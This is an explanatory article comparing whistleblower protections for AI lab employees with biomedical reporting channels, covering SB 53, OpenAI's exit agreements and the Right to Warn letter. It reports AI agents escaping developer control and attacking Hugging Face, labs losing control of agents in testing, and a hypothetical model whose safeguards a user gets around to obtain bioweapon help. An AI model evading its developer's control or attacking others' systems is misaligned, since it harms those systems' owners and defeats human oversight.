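# Whistleblower channels for AI lab employees compared with biomedical reporting mechanisms

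## How reporting channels work, and who uses them in AI and biomedicine

A whistleblower learns of wrongdoing or danger through their work and reports it to someone who could act on it. A reporting channel is the route that report takes, including who may use it, who receives it and what the recipient must do. American laboratories, hospitals and drug companies have had channels for decades for reporting faked research, harm to trial participants, laboratory accidents and false billing. Channels made for AI companies are much newer, and some exist only in proposed legislation.

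Researchers most often use the definition of whistleblowing from Near and Miceli's *Organizational dissidence* (1985), in which current or former members of an organisation disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to people or bodies that may be able to do something about them. Legal protection is usually narrower. Many existing laws protect only people who report a violation of law, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert study that California's governor requested. Someone who reports immoral but legal conduct can therefore be a whistleblower under Near and Miceli's definition and have no legal protection.

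### The stages of a report

*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal think tank LawAI, describes a hypothetical case in which internal tests reveal a dangerous flaw in an AI model. Once a user gets around its safeguards with a little careful wording, the model gives very effective help with making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants to tell the government. A biomedical counterpart would be a study coordinator who finds that the doctor running a drug trial has altered patients' laboratory results so that the patients qualify for the trial. Near and Miceli treat whistleblowing as a process rather than a single event, and both employees have several steps ahead of them.

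Before anyone can report a problem, someone has to notice it and recognise it as one. The coordinator can compare the original laboratory sheet with the altered copy, but the AI tester has a test score and must judge for herself what a stranger could do with the model. Sometimes nobody notices in time. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models. OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The state alleges that the company had ignored or missed warning signs in the weeks before. If OpenAI's employees did not see the attack,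 they could not have reported it, but someone might have reported those earlier signs.

Employees must then decide whether to speak up. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined 30 whistleblowers drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. Fear of retaliation, social pressure and doubt that anyone would act on the report each appeared in between 40% and 80% of the cases. All 30 went ahead anyway, so the figures don't measure how often the same worries keep people quiet. Legal uncertainty makes the decision harder. Where no statute applies, earlier court decisions may still protect an employee, but LawAI warns that even with a lawyer's help it is often hard to predict whether a court would apply them.

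The person must also choose between an internal channel, such as a manager, a compliance office or the board, and an external one, such as a regulator. Many people report internally first and go outside the organisation when nothing happens. The choice can determine whether the law protects them, because protection tends to depend on both the subject of the report and whether the person followed the set procedure, as Bommasani and colleagues explain. California's general whistleblower statute, for example, covers reports to a government agency or within the company, so it might not protect a tester who went to a newspaper instead.

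The recipient next has to assess whether the report is true and whether it is theirs to deal with. How well they can do this depends largely on their powers. A compliance office can read internal messages, but it answers to executives whom the report may concern. A journalist can publish but cannot compel anyone to hand over a document. A state attorney general can compel people to hand over documents. California's attorney general served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena on 30 September 2026, less than seven weeks before suing the company, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

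After a report, a journal may retract a paper, a company may withdraw a product, a regulator may issue a fine, or an official may write a letter closing the file. California's suit shows some of what a state can seek, however it first learned of a matter. The suit asks for court orders to end the alleged practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation.

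The last stage concerns retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other harm that someone suffers because they reported. Legal remedies mostly come afterwards, when the employee sues or complains to a government agency and asks for money or their old job back. Reporting harmed the career prospects of between 43% and 57% of the 30 whistleblowers in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies*. Four received death threats, including three employees of private companies. Cases often become notable because they were large or ended badly, so these figures may well overstate the risks to an ordinary reporter.

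### Wrongdoing, required notices and learning

People often use "reporting" for three activities that have different purposes and need different laws. Suppose a hospital's infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a vein at a set rate, sometimes run too fast, and a patient dies.

A nurse who discovers that managers hid a fault and tells a regulator is a whistleblower. She decides whether to report, and the hospital would often prefer that she did not. A law to protect her has to define which reports it covers and what she can claim if the hospital punishes her.

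Federal rules on medical devices also require the hospital to notify the manufacturer and the Food and Drug Administration of the death, whether or not anyone did anything wrong. Because the report is mandatory, making it takes little courage. Bommasani and colleagues explain that lawmakers who set up such a system must decide which events count, what information the report must contain, who must or may send it, and who receives it. Airlines and carmakers have similar duties, and AI developers now have some under California and EU rules, which Kodama and Chen (2026) summarise for laboratory staff in *Frontier AI safety regulations*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws that New York and Illinois have enacted alongside California's.

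The obvious weakness of self-reporting is that the organisation describes its own failures. According to Xinhua, California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. A company can have good reasons not to publish every incident, but an employee may know about the unpublished ones.

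Other reports are meant to help hospitals learn from errors. A nurse who spots the wrong rate on a pump's display and corrects it in time may have nobody to accuse, but other hospitals with that pump could learn from her report. Doctors and hospitals have long feared that a written account of an error will be used in a malpractice suit. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 addresses that fear. The nurse reports the near miss inside her hospital, which can pass her account to a patient safety organisation, an outside body listed by the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. That organisation pools reports from many hospitals, looks for patterns and sends back advice. Hospitals take part voluntarily.

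Her account then counts as "patient safety work product", which the Act makes privileged and confidential. The privilege means that the parties to a lawsuit generally cannot subpoena it or present it to a court or disciplinary board. Whoever holds it may disclose it only under listed exceptions, and the federal health department can fine those who break this rule. One exception allows disclosure in a criminal case if a judge first examines the material in private and finds that it contains evidence of a crime that the court could not reasonably get elsewhere. The privilege does not cover the patient's chart or billing records, and the hospital still has a duty to notify the Food and Drug Administration. The Act also forbids the hospital from punishing an employee who makes such a report in good faith.

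Under this arrangement, a patient who sues may never see the frankest account of what went wrong. A nurse who wants the authorities to stop a dangerous surgeon needs a different channel, because a patient safety organisation cannot suspend a licence and must keep what she tells it confidential.

Aviation has a well-known system of the same type. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so the agency that reads a pilot's report is not the one that licenses the pilot. The AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which Bommasani and colleagues describe, instead scans news coverage for AI incidents and estimates their size. It helps count incidents the press has already found, but an engineer cannot use it to report a near miss confidentially.

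### Who receives biomedical reports

Biomedical cases often involve four American bodies. The Office of Research Integrity, part of the Department of Health and Human Services, oversees how universities and other institutions handle allegations of misconduct in research funded by the Public Health Service. Ethics review boards, called institutional review boards in American rules, approve studies on people before they start, monitor them and can suspend them. The Office for Human Research Protections, in the same department, enforces the federal rules that protect participants in studies the department conducts or funds. The Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs, medical devices and vaccines and inspects the trials behind them, including those funded by private companies.

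Their work overlaps, so the altered laboratory results in the coordinator's case could be falsification for the Office of Research Integrity, a danger to participants for the review board, and unreliable evidence for the Food and Drug Administration. She may not know which to call, but each has staff and written procedures for a report like hers.

### AI companies from May 2024 to late 2026

The AI side has a shorter history, and much of it took place in public.

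- In May 2024 news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign away the right to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned, an episode that Bullock and Arnold (2025) recount.
- In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch describe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026).
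- In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in Congress.
- In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which protects certain AI whistleblowers and took effect at the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*.
- In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, and said that her objection had nothing to do with it.
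- In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.
- In July 2026 the OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face.
- In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic after three years with a public warning in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).
- Later that month OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that commits companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, a promise that Koch criticises as self-policing in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026).
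- On 5 October 2026 Coxon testified before the New York City Council, as the Jamaica Observer's *‘Reckless’ AI firms can’t control models, says whistleblower* (2026) relates.
- On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said that it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust", while the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).
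- On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

Almost none of these events was a report made through a channel. The open letter and Coxon's posts went straight to the public. The three researchers, by their own account, were not blowing a whistle. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that the company had brought in to investigate the attack. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI replied that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reports. The public record is bound to favour disputes like this one, because newspapers don't learn of concerns that an engineer raises and a manager quickly fixes.

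### Broken rules and dangers without rules

The coordinator in the drug trial can cite a specific rule, which the AI tester may be unable to do. US federal rules define research misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and altering laboratory results is falsification. Whoever assesses her report can compare the facts with that definition. Most biomedical channels similarly help to enforce rules that already exist.

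Many AI concerns are about dangers that no rule yet forbids. As LawAI pointed out before California passed SB 53, the state's general statute would not protect the tester who reported the release of the dangerous model unless the release broke some law. The official who received her report would also have a harder task, because he would have to judge the likelihood and severity of a harm that has not happened. Coxon, for example, told the council that the leading companies have no known way to stop an AI system from adopting goals that nobody gave it, according to the Jamaica Observer. If he is right, it is not obvious which law anyone has broken.

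The difference is one of degree. Review boards must also be told about unexpected risks to trial participants, even when nobody is at fault, and AI developers face more rules than they did in 2024. Laws that aren't specific to AI can also apply to AI companies, as in California's suit, which relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, but that suit came after the attack. Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger protection, imagine an employee who foresaw the breakout and warned a government body beforehand. They consider it unclear whether existing law would have protected that person.

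## Contracts that keep employees from speaking

A contract can restrict what an employee may report before she has anything to report. Technology companies often ask new employees to sign nondisclosure agreements, which are promises to keep the company's confidential information secret. OpenAI also asked departing employees to sign nondisparagement agreements, in which they promised not to criticise the company. Such a promise can cover even criticism based on public facts. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI knew about this practice until May 2024.

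### OpenAI's exit papers

Kelsey Piper (2024), a journalist at the news site Vox, revealed the practice in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, which described the agreement that departing employees received. Vox published the key documents five days later.

OpenAI's hold over its employees came from the way it paid them. As at many start-ups, much of their pay was equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, over a set period. Employees tend to think of vested equity as earned money. At OpenAI it came with conditions, which stood in the founding documents of the holding company that handled the equity. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had signed those documents in April 2023. A person who left then went through these steps:

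1. A termination letter told her to sign a release of claims within 60 days if she wanted to keep her vested equity.
2. By signing the release, she gave up legal claims against the company. Employers often ask for this and pay severance in return, but OpenAI's agreement offered her only the equity she had already earned.
3. In the same agreement she promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of her life.
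4. She also promised to keep the agreement secret, so that even admitting it existed would break it.
5. The deadline could be much shorter than 60 days. In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after seven.

Seven days is little time to find a lawyer who can explain a long and complex contract. When one employee asked for two more weeks, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". The secrecy clause added to the pressure, because people who had signed could not warn those who had not. It also misled outsiders, who could not tell whether a former employee was silent because she was content or because she had signed.

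Most people signed. After one person refused and hired a lawyer, OpenAI changed its threat from the possible loss of his equity to exclusion from future tender offers, the occasional sales at which holders of a private company's equity can turn it into cash. The company could then truthfully say it had taken nothing away, even though he would have been unable to sell his equity.

Daniel Kokotajlo also refused. He had joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher, according to TIME, and resigned two years later because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which he estimated was about 85% of his family's net worth. His refusal left him free to criticise the company, but a confidentiality agreement from when he was hired still limited what he could disclose.

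Piper first reported that Kokotajlo had given up his equity. OpenAI later said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no known case contradicts that. But the threat could work without being carried out, because if nearly everyone signs, the company has almost nobody to punish.

### The reversal and the complaint to the SEC

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article, saying he had not known about the provision and should have. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that it dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then showed that Kwon had signed a letter stating the 60-day demand and that Altman had signed the founding documents. Kwon's signature is harder to explain as an oversight than Altman's, because the letter put the demand in one plain sentence, while the founding documents were long. In 2025, a former employee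 disputed Altman's account of what he knew in a court declaration. According to Fortune (2025), twelve former employees were then asking to file a brief accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Anyone still under the old promise would have taken a large risk by joining them.

Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from the promise not to criticise it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The release did not cover mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price in tender offers wherever they worked, and that it did not expect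 this to change, but this fell short of a promise to let critics sell.

Equity can also discourage criticism even without a contract clause, because a public warning may lower the value of the speaker's holdings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher whose posts drew much attention in September 2026, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain from its valuation. He said he had worked there for four months, but Fortune reported three years.

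In June 2024, shortly after OpenAI's reversal, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American agency that polices investment markets. It may seem an odd place to take a dispute about AI safety. But the SEC had a rule against silencing contracts and a history of fining companies under it, and no American agency had anything similar for AI. The complaint covered employment and severance agreements as well as the exit papers. The whistleblowers' law firm listed four violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

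- The nondisparagement clauses made no exception for telling the SEC about securities violations.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they gave confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that themselves broke securities law.
- Employees gave up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for each improper contract, and make it tell past and present employees about the violations and their right to report. They also asked for an order to correct what they called a culture of secrecy. According to The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024), OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures and that it had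 already removed the nondisparagement terms. Removing those terms alone would not have addressed the other three allegations.

In a letter to Altman on 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) requested the revised agreements, a count of employees' requests to disclose information to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023. The count was a good thing to request because a company that requires consent should have a record of who asked for it. The Washington Post (2024) reported the next day that OpenAI had not yet given Grassley's staff the agreements, although the company said publicly that it had voided the nondisparagement terms in May and updated its documents.

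The whistleblowers' lawyer said that the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. No penalty against OpenAI over the agreements has become public. A penalty has probably become less likely, because the SEC now puts less emphasis on this kind of case, according to the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). The complaint's effect is therefore hard to identify. OpenAI made its main concessions before the complaint, within days of press coverage.

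### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI released former staff from non-disparagement terms, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) asked AI companies to commit to four principles. By TIME's count, eleven of the letter's thirteen signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

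The signatories gave most of their reasons in an introduction, and these fit the principles roughly as follows:

1. Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. The signatories explained that broad confidentiality agreements left them able to raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address them.
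2. Companies should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with an independent expert organisation. Some signatories feared retaliation, given the industry's history, and they did not trust companies with strong financial incentives to oversee themselves.
3. Companies should support open criticism and let employees take concerns to those same bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets. Without effective government oversight, the signatories argued, employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account.
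4. Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws would often not help such people, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The first principle covers only criticism "for risk-related concerns". A company could honour it and still forbid former employees to complain publicly about their managers. The fourth goes much further, since it would protect people who break a confidentiality agreement that may be reasonable.

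### The case for confidentiality

The companies' main argument is that whistleblower protections could expose trade secrets. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing such protections for this reason, according to The Information. The worry has some basis. LawAI, which supports stronger protection, warns that if a law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's model weights by hiring one well-placed employee. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and someone who copies them can run the model. Companies would also have less reason to pay for research if competitors could soon have the results.

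Security is a separate concern, and here secrecy may serve the public interest. If the AI tester whose company released a model that helps with biological weapons publishes the wording that gets around its safeguards, she warns the public but also shows people how to misuse the model. LawAI notes that disclosures about dangerous capabilities could help hostile states and criminals reproduce those capabilities.

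Confidentiality may also make internal debate more honest. An engineer who expects her messages to appear in a newspaper might not write that a safety test was badly designed. The legal privilege for hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations rests on a similar argument.

These arguments support nondisclosure agreements, but they do little to justify a ban on criticism that reveals no secret. A company could argue that former insiders carry special authority and that it may be unable to rebut them without revealing its own secrets. Both sides of a settled dispute may also want the accusations to end. But those reasons would support a promise that is negotiated, made in exchange for new money, and limited in time. OpenAI's agreement had no end date, and people signed it to keep what they had already earned.

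The signatories accepted that companies should protect trade secrets and that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists, but argued that until then employees should be free to take their concerns to the public.

The difficulty is who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If employees decide, one of them may publish something dangerous in good faith, but if companies decide, they may silence someone who is right. An outside recipient with the expertise to judge the information would ease the problem, which is partly why the other principles depend so much on the second. The letter's case on candour is less developed. Its third principle depends on people arguing more honestly when they can take a concern outside, and the companies' argument depends on the opposite.

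A company can also cite confidentiality as its reason for firing someone, as OpenAI did with the three safety researchers in October 2026. Such a dispute can arise even if the employee never promised not to criticize the company.

### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Medical research had its own dispute over a silencing contract in the 1990s. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, was testing the drug deferiprone on patients with thalassaemia, an inherited anaemia. The blood transfusions that keep these patients alive slowly overload their bodies with iron, which deferiprone removes. The drug company Apotex sponsored the trials. A contract Olivieri signed in 1993 barred her from revealing results during the trial, or for a year afterwards, without the company's written consent.

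In 1996 Olivieri concluded that the drug was losing its effect in some patients. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data. She took the matter to the hospital's ethics review board, which told her to inform the patients. Apotex then ended the trials and warned her of legal action if she disclosed her findings, but she told the patients anyway. She later suspected that the drug could also damage the liver, and in 1998 she and her colleagues published their results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

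The hospital gave Olivieri little effective help, and in January 1999 it removed her as head of its programme for inherited blood disorders. An inquiry commissioned by the Canadian Association of University Teachers cleared her in 2001 and criticised both the hospital and the University of Toronto for failing to support her. The scientific dispute lasted longer. European regulators approved deferiprone in 1999 and American regulators in 2011, in both cases for patients whom other treatments did not suit or help enough. The approvals don't settle whether she was right about every risk. Her patients were entitled to hear about a serious concern while experts still disagreed, and a right to warn them only after she was proved correct would not have allowed that.

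In response, the University of Toronto and its teaching hospitals adopted a common policy in 2001 against contract terms that let a sponsor stop researchers from telling trial participants about risks. The same year, editors of several leading medical journals announced they would not consider studies whose sponsors could block publication. Canada's national policy on research ethics now calls undue limits on publishing trial findings unethical, and it advises institutions to set written rules on which confidentiality clauses they will accept.

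The changes were incomplete. Mello, Clarridge and Studdert surveyed administrators at American medical schools for a study published in 2005. More than 85% said their offices would reject a clause that let the sponsor decide whether to publish the results. But 41% would allow a sponsor to bar researchers from sharing data with outsiders after a trial, and another 24% were unsure.

This solution would be hard to copy in AI. Olivieri worked for a hospital, not for Apotex, so her employer could refuse the company's terms in future. The journals had influence because drug companies want their results published. An AI lab employee signs directly with the company whose conduct may worry her, and she has no university to negotiate for her or review board to order a disclosure. Outside researchers who test models under contract are closer to Olivieri's position, and their institutions could adopt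 a rule like Toronto's.

Toronto's rule also protects warnings to the people at risk. In a drug trial, those people are a known group of patients, but a widely used AI model may put the whole public at risk. An equivalent rule for AI labs would therefore have to protect some public statements.

### Laws that override silencing clauses

An AI employee has no institution to refuse a clause for her, so she depends on laws that make it unenforceable. The table shows what the main laws cover. They include the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law whose whistleblower immunity dates from 2016, and California's Silenced No More Act, which took effect in 2022.

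| Law or bill | What a contract cannot block | What the company can still enforce |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Telling the SEC about a possible securities violation | Bans on telling anyone else, including the public |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Giving trade secrets in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Secrecy towards the press, and about dangers that break no law |
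| SB 53 (California) | Reports by covered employees of catastrophic risks or violations of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people in the company | Bans on public criticism, and on reports of smaller risks that break no law |
| Silenced No More Act (California) | Telling anyone about unlawful acts in the workplace | Bans on criticising lawful conduct |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Protected reports to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor | Bans on public criticism |
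| EU Whistleblower Directive | Reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields and, under strict conditions, public disclosure of them | Bans on criticism that reveals no such breach |

Rule 21F-17 has the longest enforcement record. It forbids any action to impede someone from contacting the SEC about a possible securities violation, including a threat to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 because it made witnesses in internal investigations promise not to discuss their interviews without permission from its lawyers. The SEC knew of no employee whom the wording had stopped, but the wording alone violated the rule. Private companies such as OpenAI also have to comply (Whistleblower Network News, *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, 2024). The difficulty for an AI employee is that she would have to present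 a safety problem as a possible securities violation, for instance because the company had misled investors about it.

The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act addresses a different threat, which is that a company will sue an employee or have her prosecuted for stealing trade secrets. Employers must mention the immunity in contracts that cover trade secrets. An employer that leaves it out cannot collect extra damages or legal fees if it later sues the employee who signed the contract under the act. The immunity applies to liability under trade secret law, and its text does not expressly cover claims for breach of contract. An employee whose agreement covers more than trade secrets may therefore still face such a claim.

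SB 53 is the only enacted law in the table written for AI companies. It bars frontier developers from adopting or enforcing any contract, rule or policy that prevents the protected reports, as Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* explains. Developers must also tell employees about their rights, either in the workplace or through a yearly written notice that employees acknowledge. This matters because employees who don't know a clause is void may still be afraid to speak. The ban protects only employees who deal with the most serious safety risks, and the law does not mention former employees, although OpenAI's lifelong promise was aimed at them.

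Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover former as well as current employees. Its non-waiver clause would prevent anyone from signing away the rights in the bill, whether in an employment contract or in an agreement to take future disputes to private arbitration. LawAI considers this kind of provision essential, because without one a company can neutralise a whistleblower law by having employees sign a broad nondisclosure agreement. But a non-waiver clause is weaker than a ban in one respect, because a company can still put a waiver in its contracts, and employees have to know that it is unenforceable. Grassley's office has stressed that the legislation would not end nondisclosure agreements or companies' right to confidentiality.

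The EU directive has a similar non-waiver clause. It also says that someone who makes a protected report has not broken a duty of secrecy if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. British law voids any agreement insofar as it would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can concern a danger to health or safety even if nobody has broken the law. That could help staff at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, though workers must meet much stricter conditions to go to the press than to go to a regulator.

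These laws give the least protection to public criticism. Suppose a former employee of a Californian AI company writes a newspaper article arguing that the company tested a new model too hastily. She uses only published facts, and the company has broken no law. Rule 21F-17 does not apply because she wrote to a newspaper, and trade secret immunity is irrelevant because she revealed no secret. Newspapers are not among the recipients in SB 53 or Grassley's bill. The Silenced No More Act covers statements to anyone, but only about unlawful acts. If she had signed a promise like OpenAI's, she could only hope that a judge would refuse to enforce it as contrary to public policy. LawAI writes that courts sometimes do this for whistleblowers, but the possibility of losing can be enough to keep someone quiet.

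OpenAI's former employees can now write such an article because the company released them from their promise. American law did not require this, and LawAI points out that the law that allowed the exit papers has not changed. To give employees elsewhere the same freedom, legislators would have to enact the letter's first principle, so that no company could enforce a promise not to criticise it over risks, whoever hears the criticism.

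## Who AI laws and bills protect, and for reporting what

Whether a law that voids a silencing clause protects a worker usually depends on her job, what she reports and what she believed when she reported it. AI laws differ most in how they treat reports of dangers that break no rule.

The table applies three sets of laws and one bill to five workers at a large AI company. Each worker has good grounds for her belief and reports to a government agency. In the first four rows the company has broken no American law.

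| Worker and report | California | New York | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester reports that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Protected | Protected | Protected if the company has not responded properly | Protected only if the company has breached EU law |
| A contractor who tests models reports the same danger | Unprotected, unless a court treats her as an employee | Protected | Same as the safety tester | Same as the safety tester |
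| An engineer with no safety duties reports the same danger | Unprotected | Protected | Same as the safety tester | Same as the safety tester |
| A safety tester reports a danger that might kill ten people | Unprotected | Protected | Same as in the first row | Same as in the first row |
| An engineer with no safety duties reports that the company ignored its own published safety framework | Protected | Probably protected from January 2027 | Protected only if the company also broke federal law or neglected a serious danger | Protected only if the company also breached EU law |

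### Breaches of law in California

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects employees in any industry who have reasonable cause to believe that their information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The protection holds even if the company turns out to have complied. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the statute does not cover contractors and does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law.

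SB 53 made this older statute more useful by placing new legal duties on AI companies. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about each new model and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Any employee, whatever her job, can report a breach of these duties. LawAI observes that employees now have legal protection for the first time when they correct a company's claims about its safety framework, but only if they go to the authorities rather than the public.

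This improves the position of the tester whose company released a model that helps with biological weapons. If the company's framework promised to hold such a model back until its safeguards worked, the release broke the framework and therefore the law. Even an accountant who learned of the violation could report it.

Companies write their own frameworks, however, and a vague one gives employees little to report. A company can also change its framework before a release, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A misleading statement doesn't violate the law if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances.

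An employee may not know whether SB 53 applies to her employer. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. But California Legislature's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) quotes a letter in which Anthropic counted itself among the frontier developers the bill would govern. More companies have probably crossed the computing threshold since January 2026, but they often keep their computing totals secret.

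### What SB 53 means by catastrophic risk

SB 53 also protects some reports about lawful conduct. A covered employee may report that her company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety", but only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. That term has several parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them:

- The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the company's development, storage, use or deployment of a model must contribute materially to the harm.
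- The harm must be very large. Either more than 50 people would die or suffer serious injuries, or damage to property would exceed $1 billion. A fall in the value of shares does not count.
- All of this harm must come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model must do one of three things. It may give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It may act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it may evade the control of its developer or user.
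- The risk must not come from information that is publicly available elsewhere in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, or from a combination with other software in which the model played no material part.

The tester's report fits this definition well, provided the model adds to what a person could already find in published sources. Many other serious dangers do not fit. LawAI notes that a cyberattack directed by a human falls outside the definition, however large. A model whose bad medical advice killed hundreds of people in different hospitals over a year would also fall outside, because it did none of the three listed things and the deaths did not come from one incident. An autonomous cyberattack that steals $2 billion from banks is a less clear case, because it could be a catastrophic risk, but the employee would still have to argue that it endangered public health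 or safety.

California law would probably not have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and warned about it, unless she could point to a broken rule. The agents' conduct matches the list, because they escaped their developer's control and attacked another company's systems. But she would also have needed reasonable cause to expect that an attack on a website for AI models would cause harm above the law's threshold.

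LawAI calls SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths unprecedented and fears that it will discourage reporting, because nobody can calculate the harm from a new kind of risk very precisely. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, told the San Francisco Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball". She was exaggerating somewhat, since the law requires reasonable cause, not proof, and federal whistleblower laws commonly use a similar standard. SB 53 is demanding because of how much the employee must reasonably believe, including the size of a disaster that hasn't happened.

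The San Francisco Public Press also reported that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects safety reports only after someone has died or been injured. The article seems to confuse two definitions. Most critical safety incidents are events that have already caused harm, but that term determines what a company must report and which employees are covered. It does not limit what a covered employee may report, and she can warn of a catastrophic risk before it harms anyone. The criticism is fairer for smaller dangers, because if an employee foresees an accident that might kill ten people and the company has broken no rule, neither SB 53 nor section 1102.5 protects her warning.

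### Which employees are covered

A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes the tester, but it is uncertain who else qualifies. The whistleblower provisions count unauthorised access to model weights that leads to a loss of property as a critical safety incident. LawAI reasons that anyone who works on information security might therefore be covered, which could include a substantial share of a company's staff. On a narrow reading, the term covers only safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. Courts may have to settle the question, but an employee whose coverage is unclear has to decide whether to report before they do.

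Both California provisions protect only employees, not contractors. This matters in AI because companies often hire outsiders for red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and other safety tests. California's Labor Code presumes that a worker is an employee unless the hiring company can show otherwise, and LawAI suggests that people who work full-time for one company on long contracts could argue that they qualify as employees. That argument would be of little help to staff of separate evaluation organisations, whom SB 53 does not protect against retaliation by the AI company.

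### How the bill became narrower

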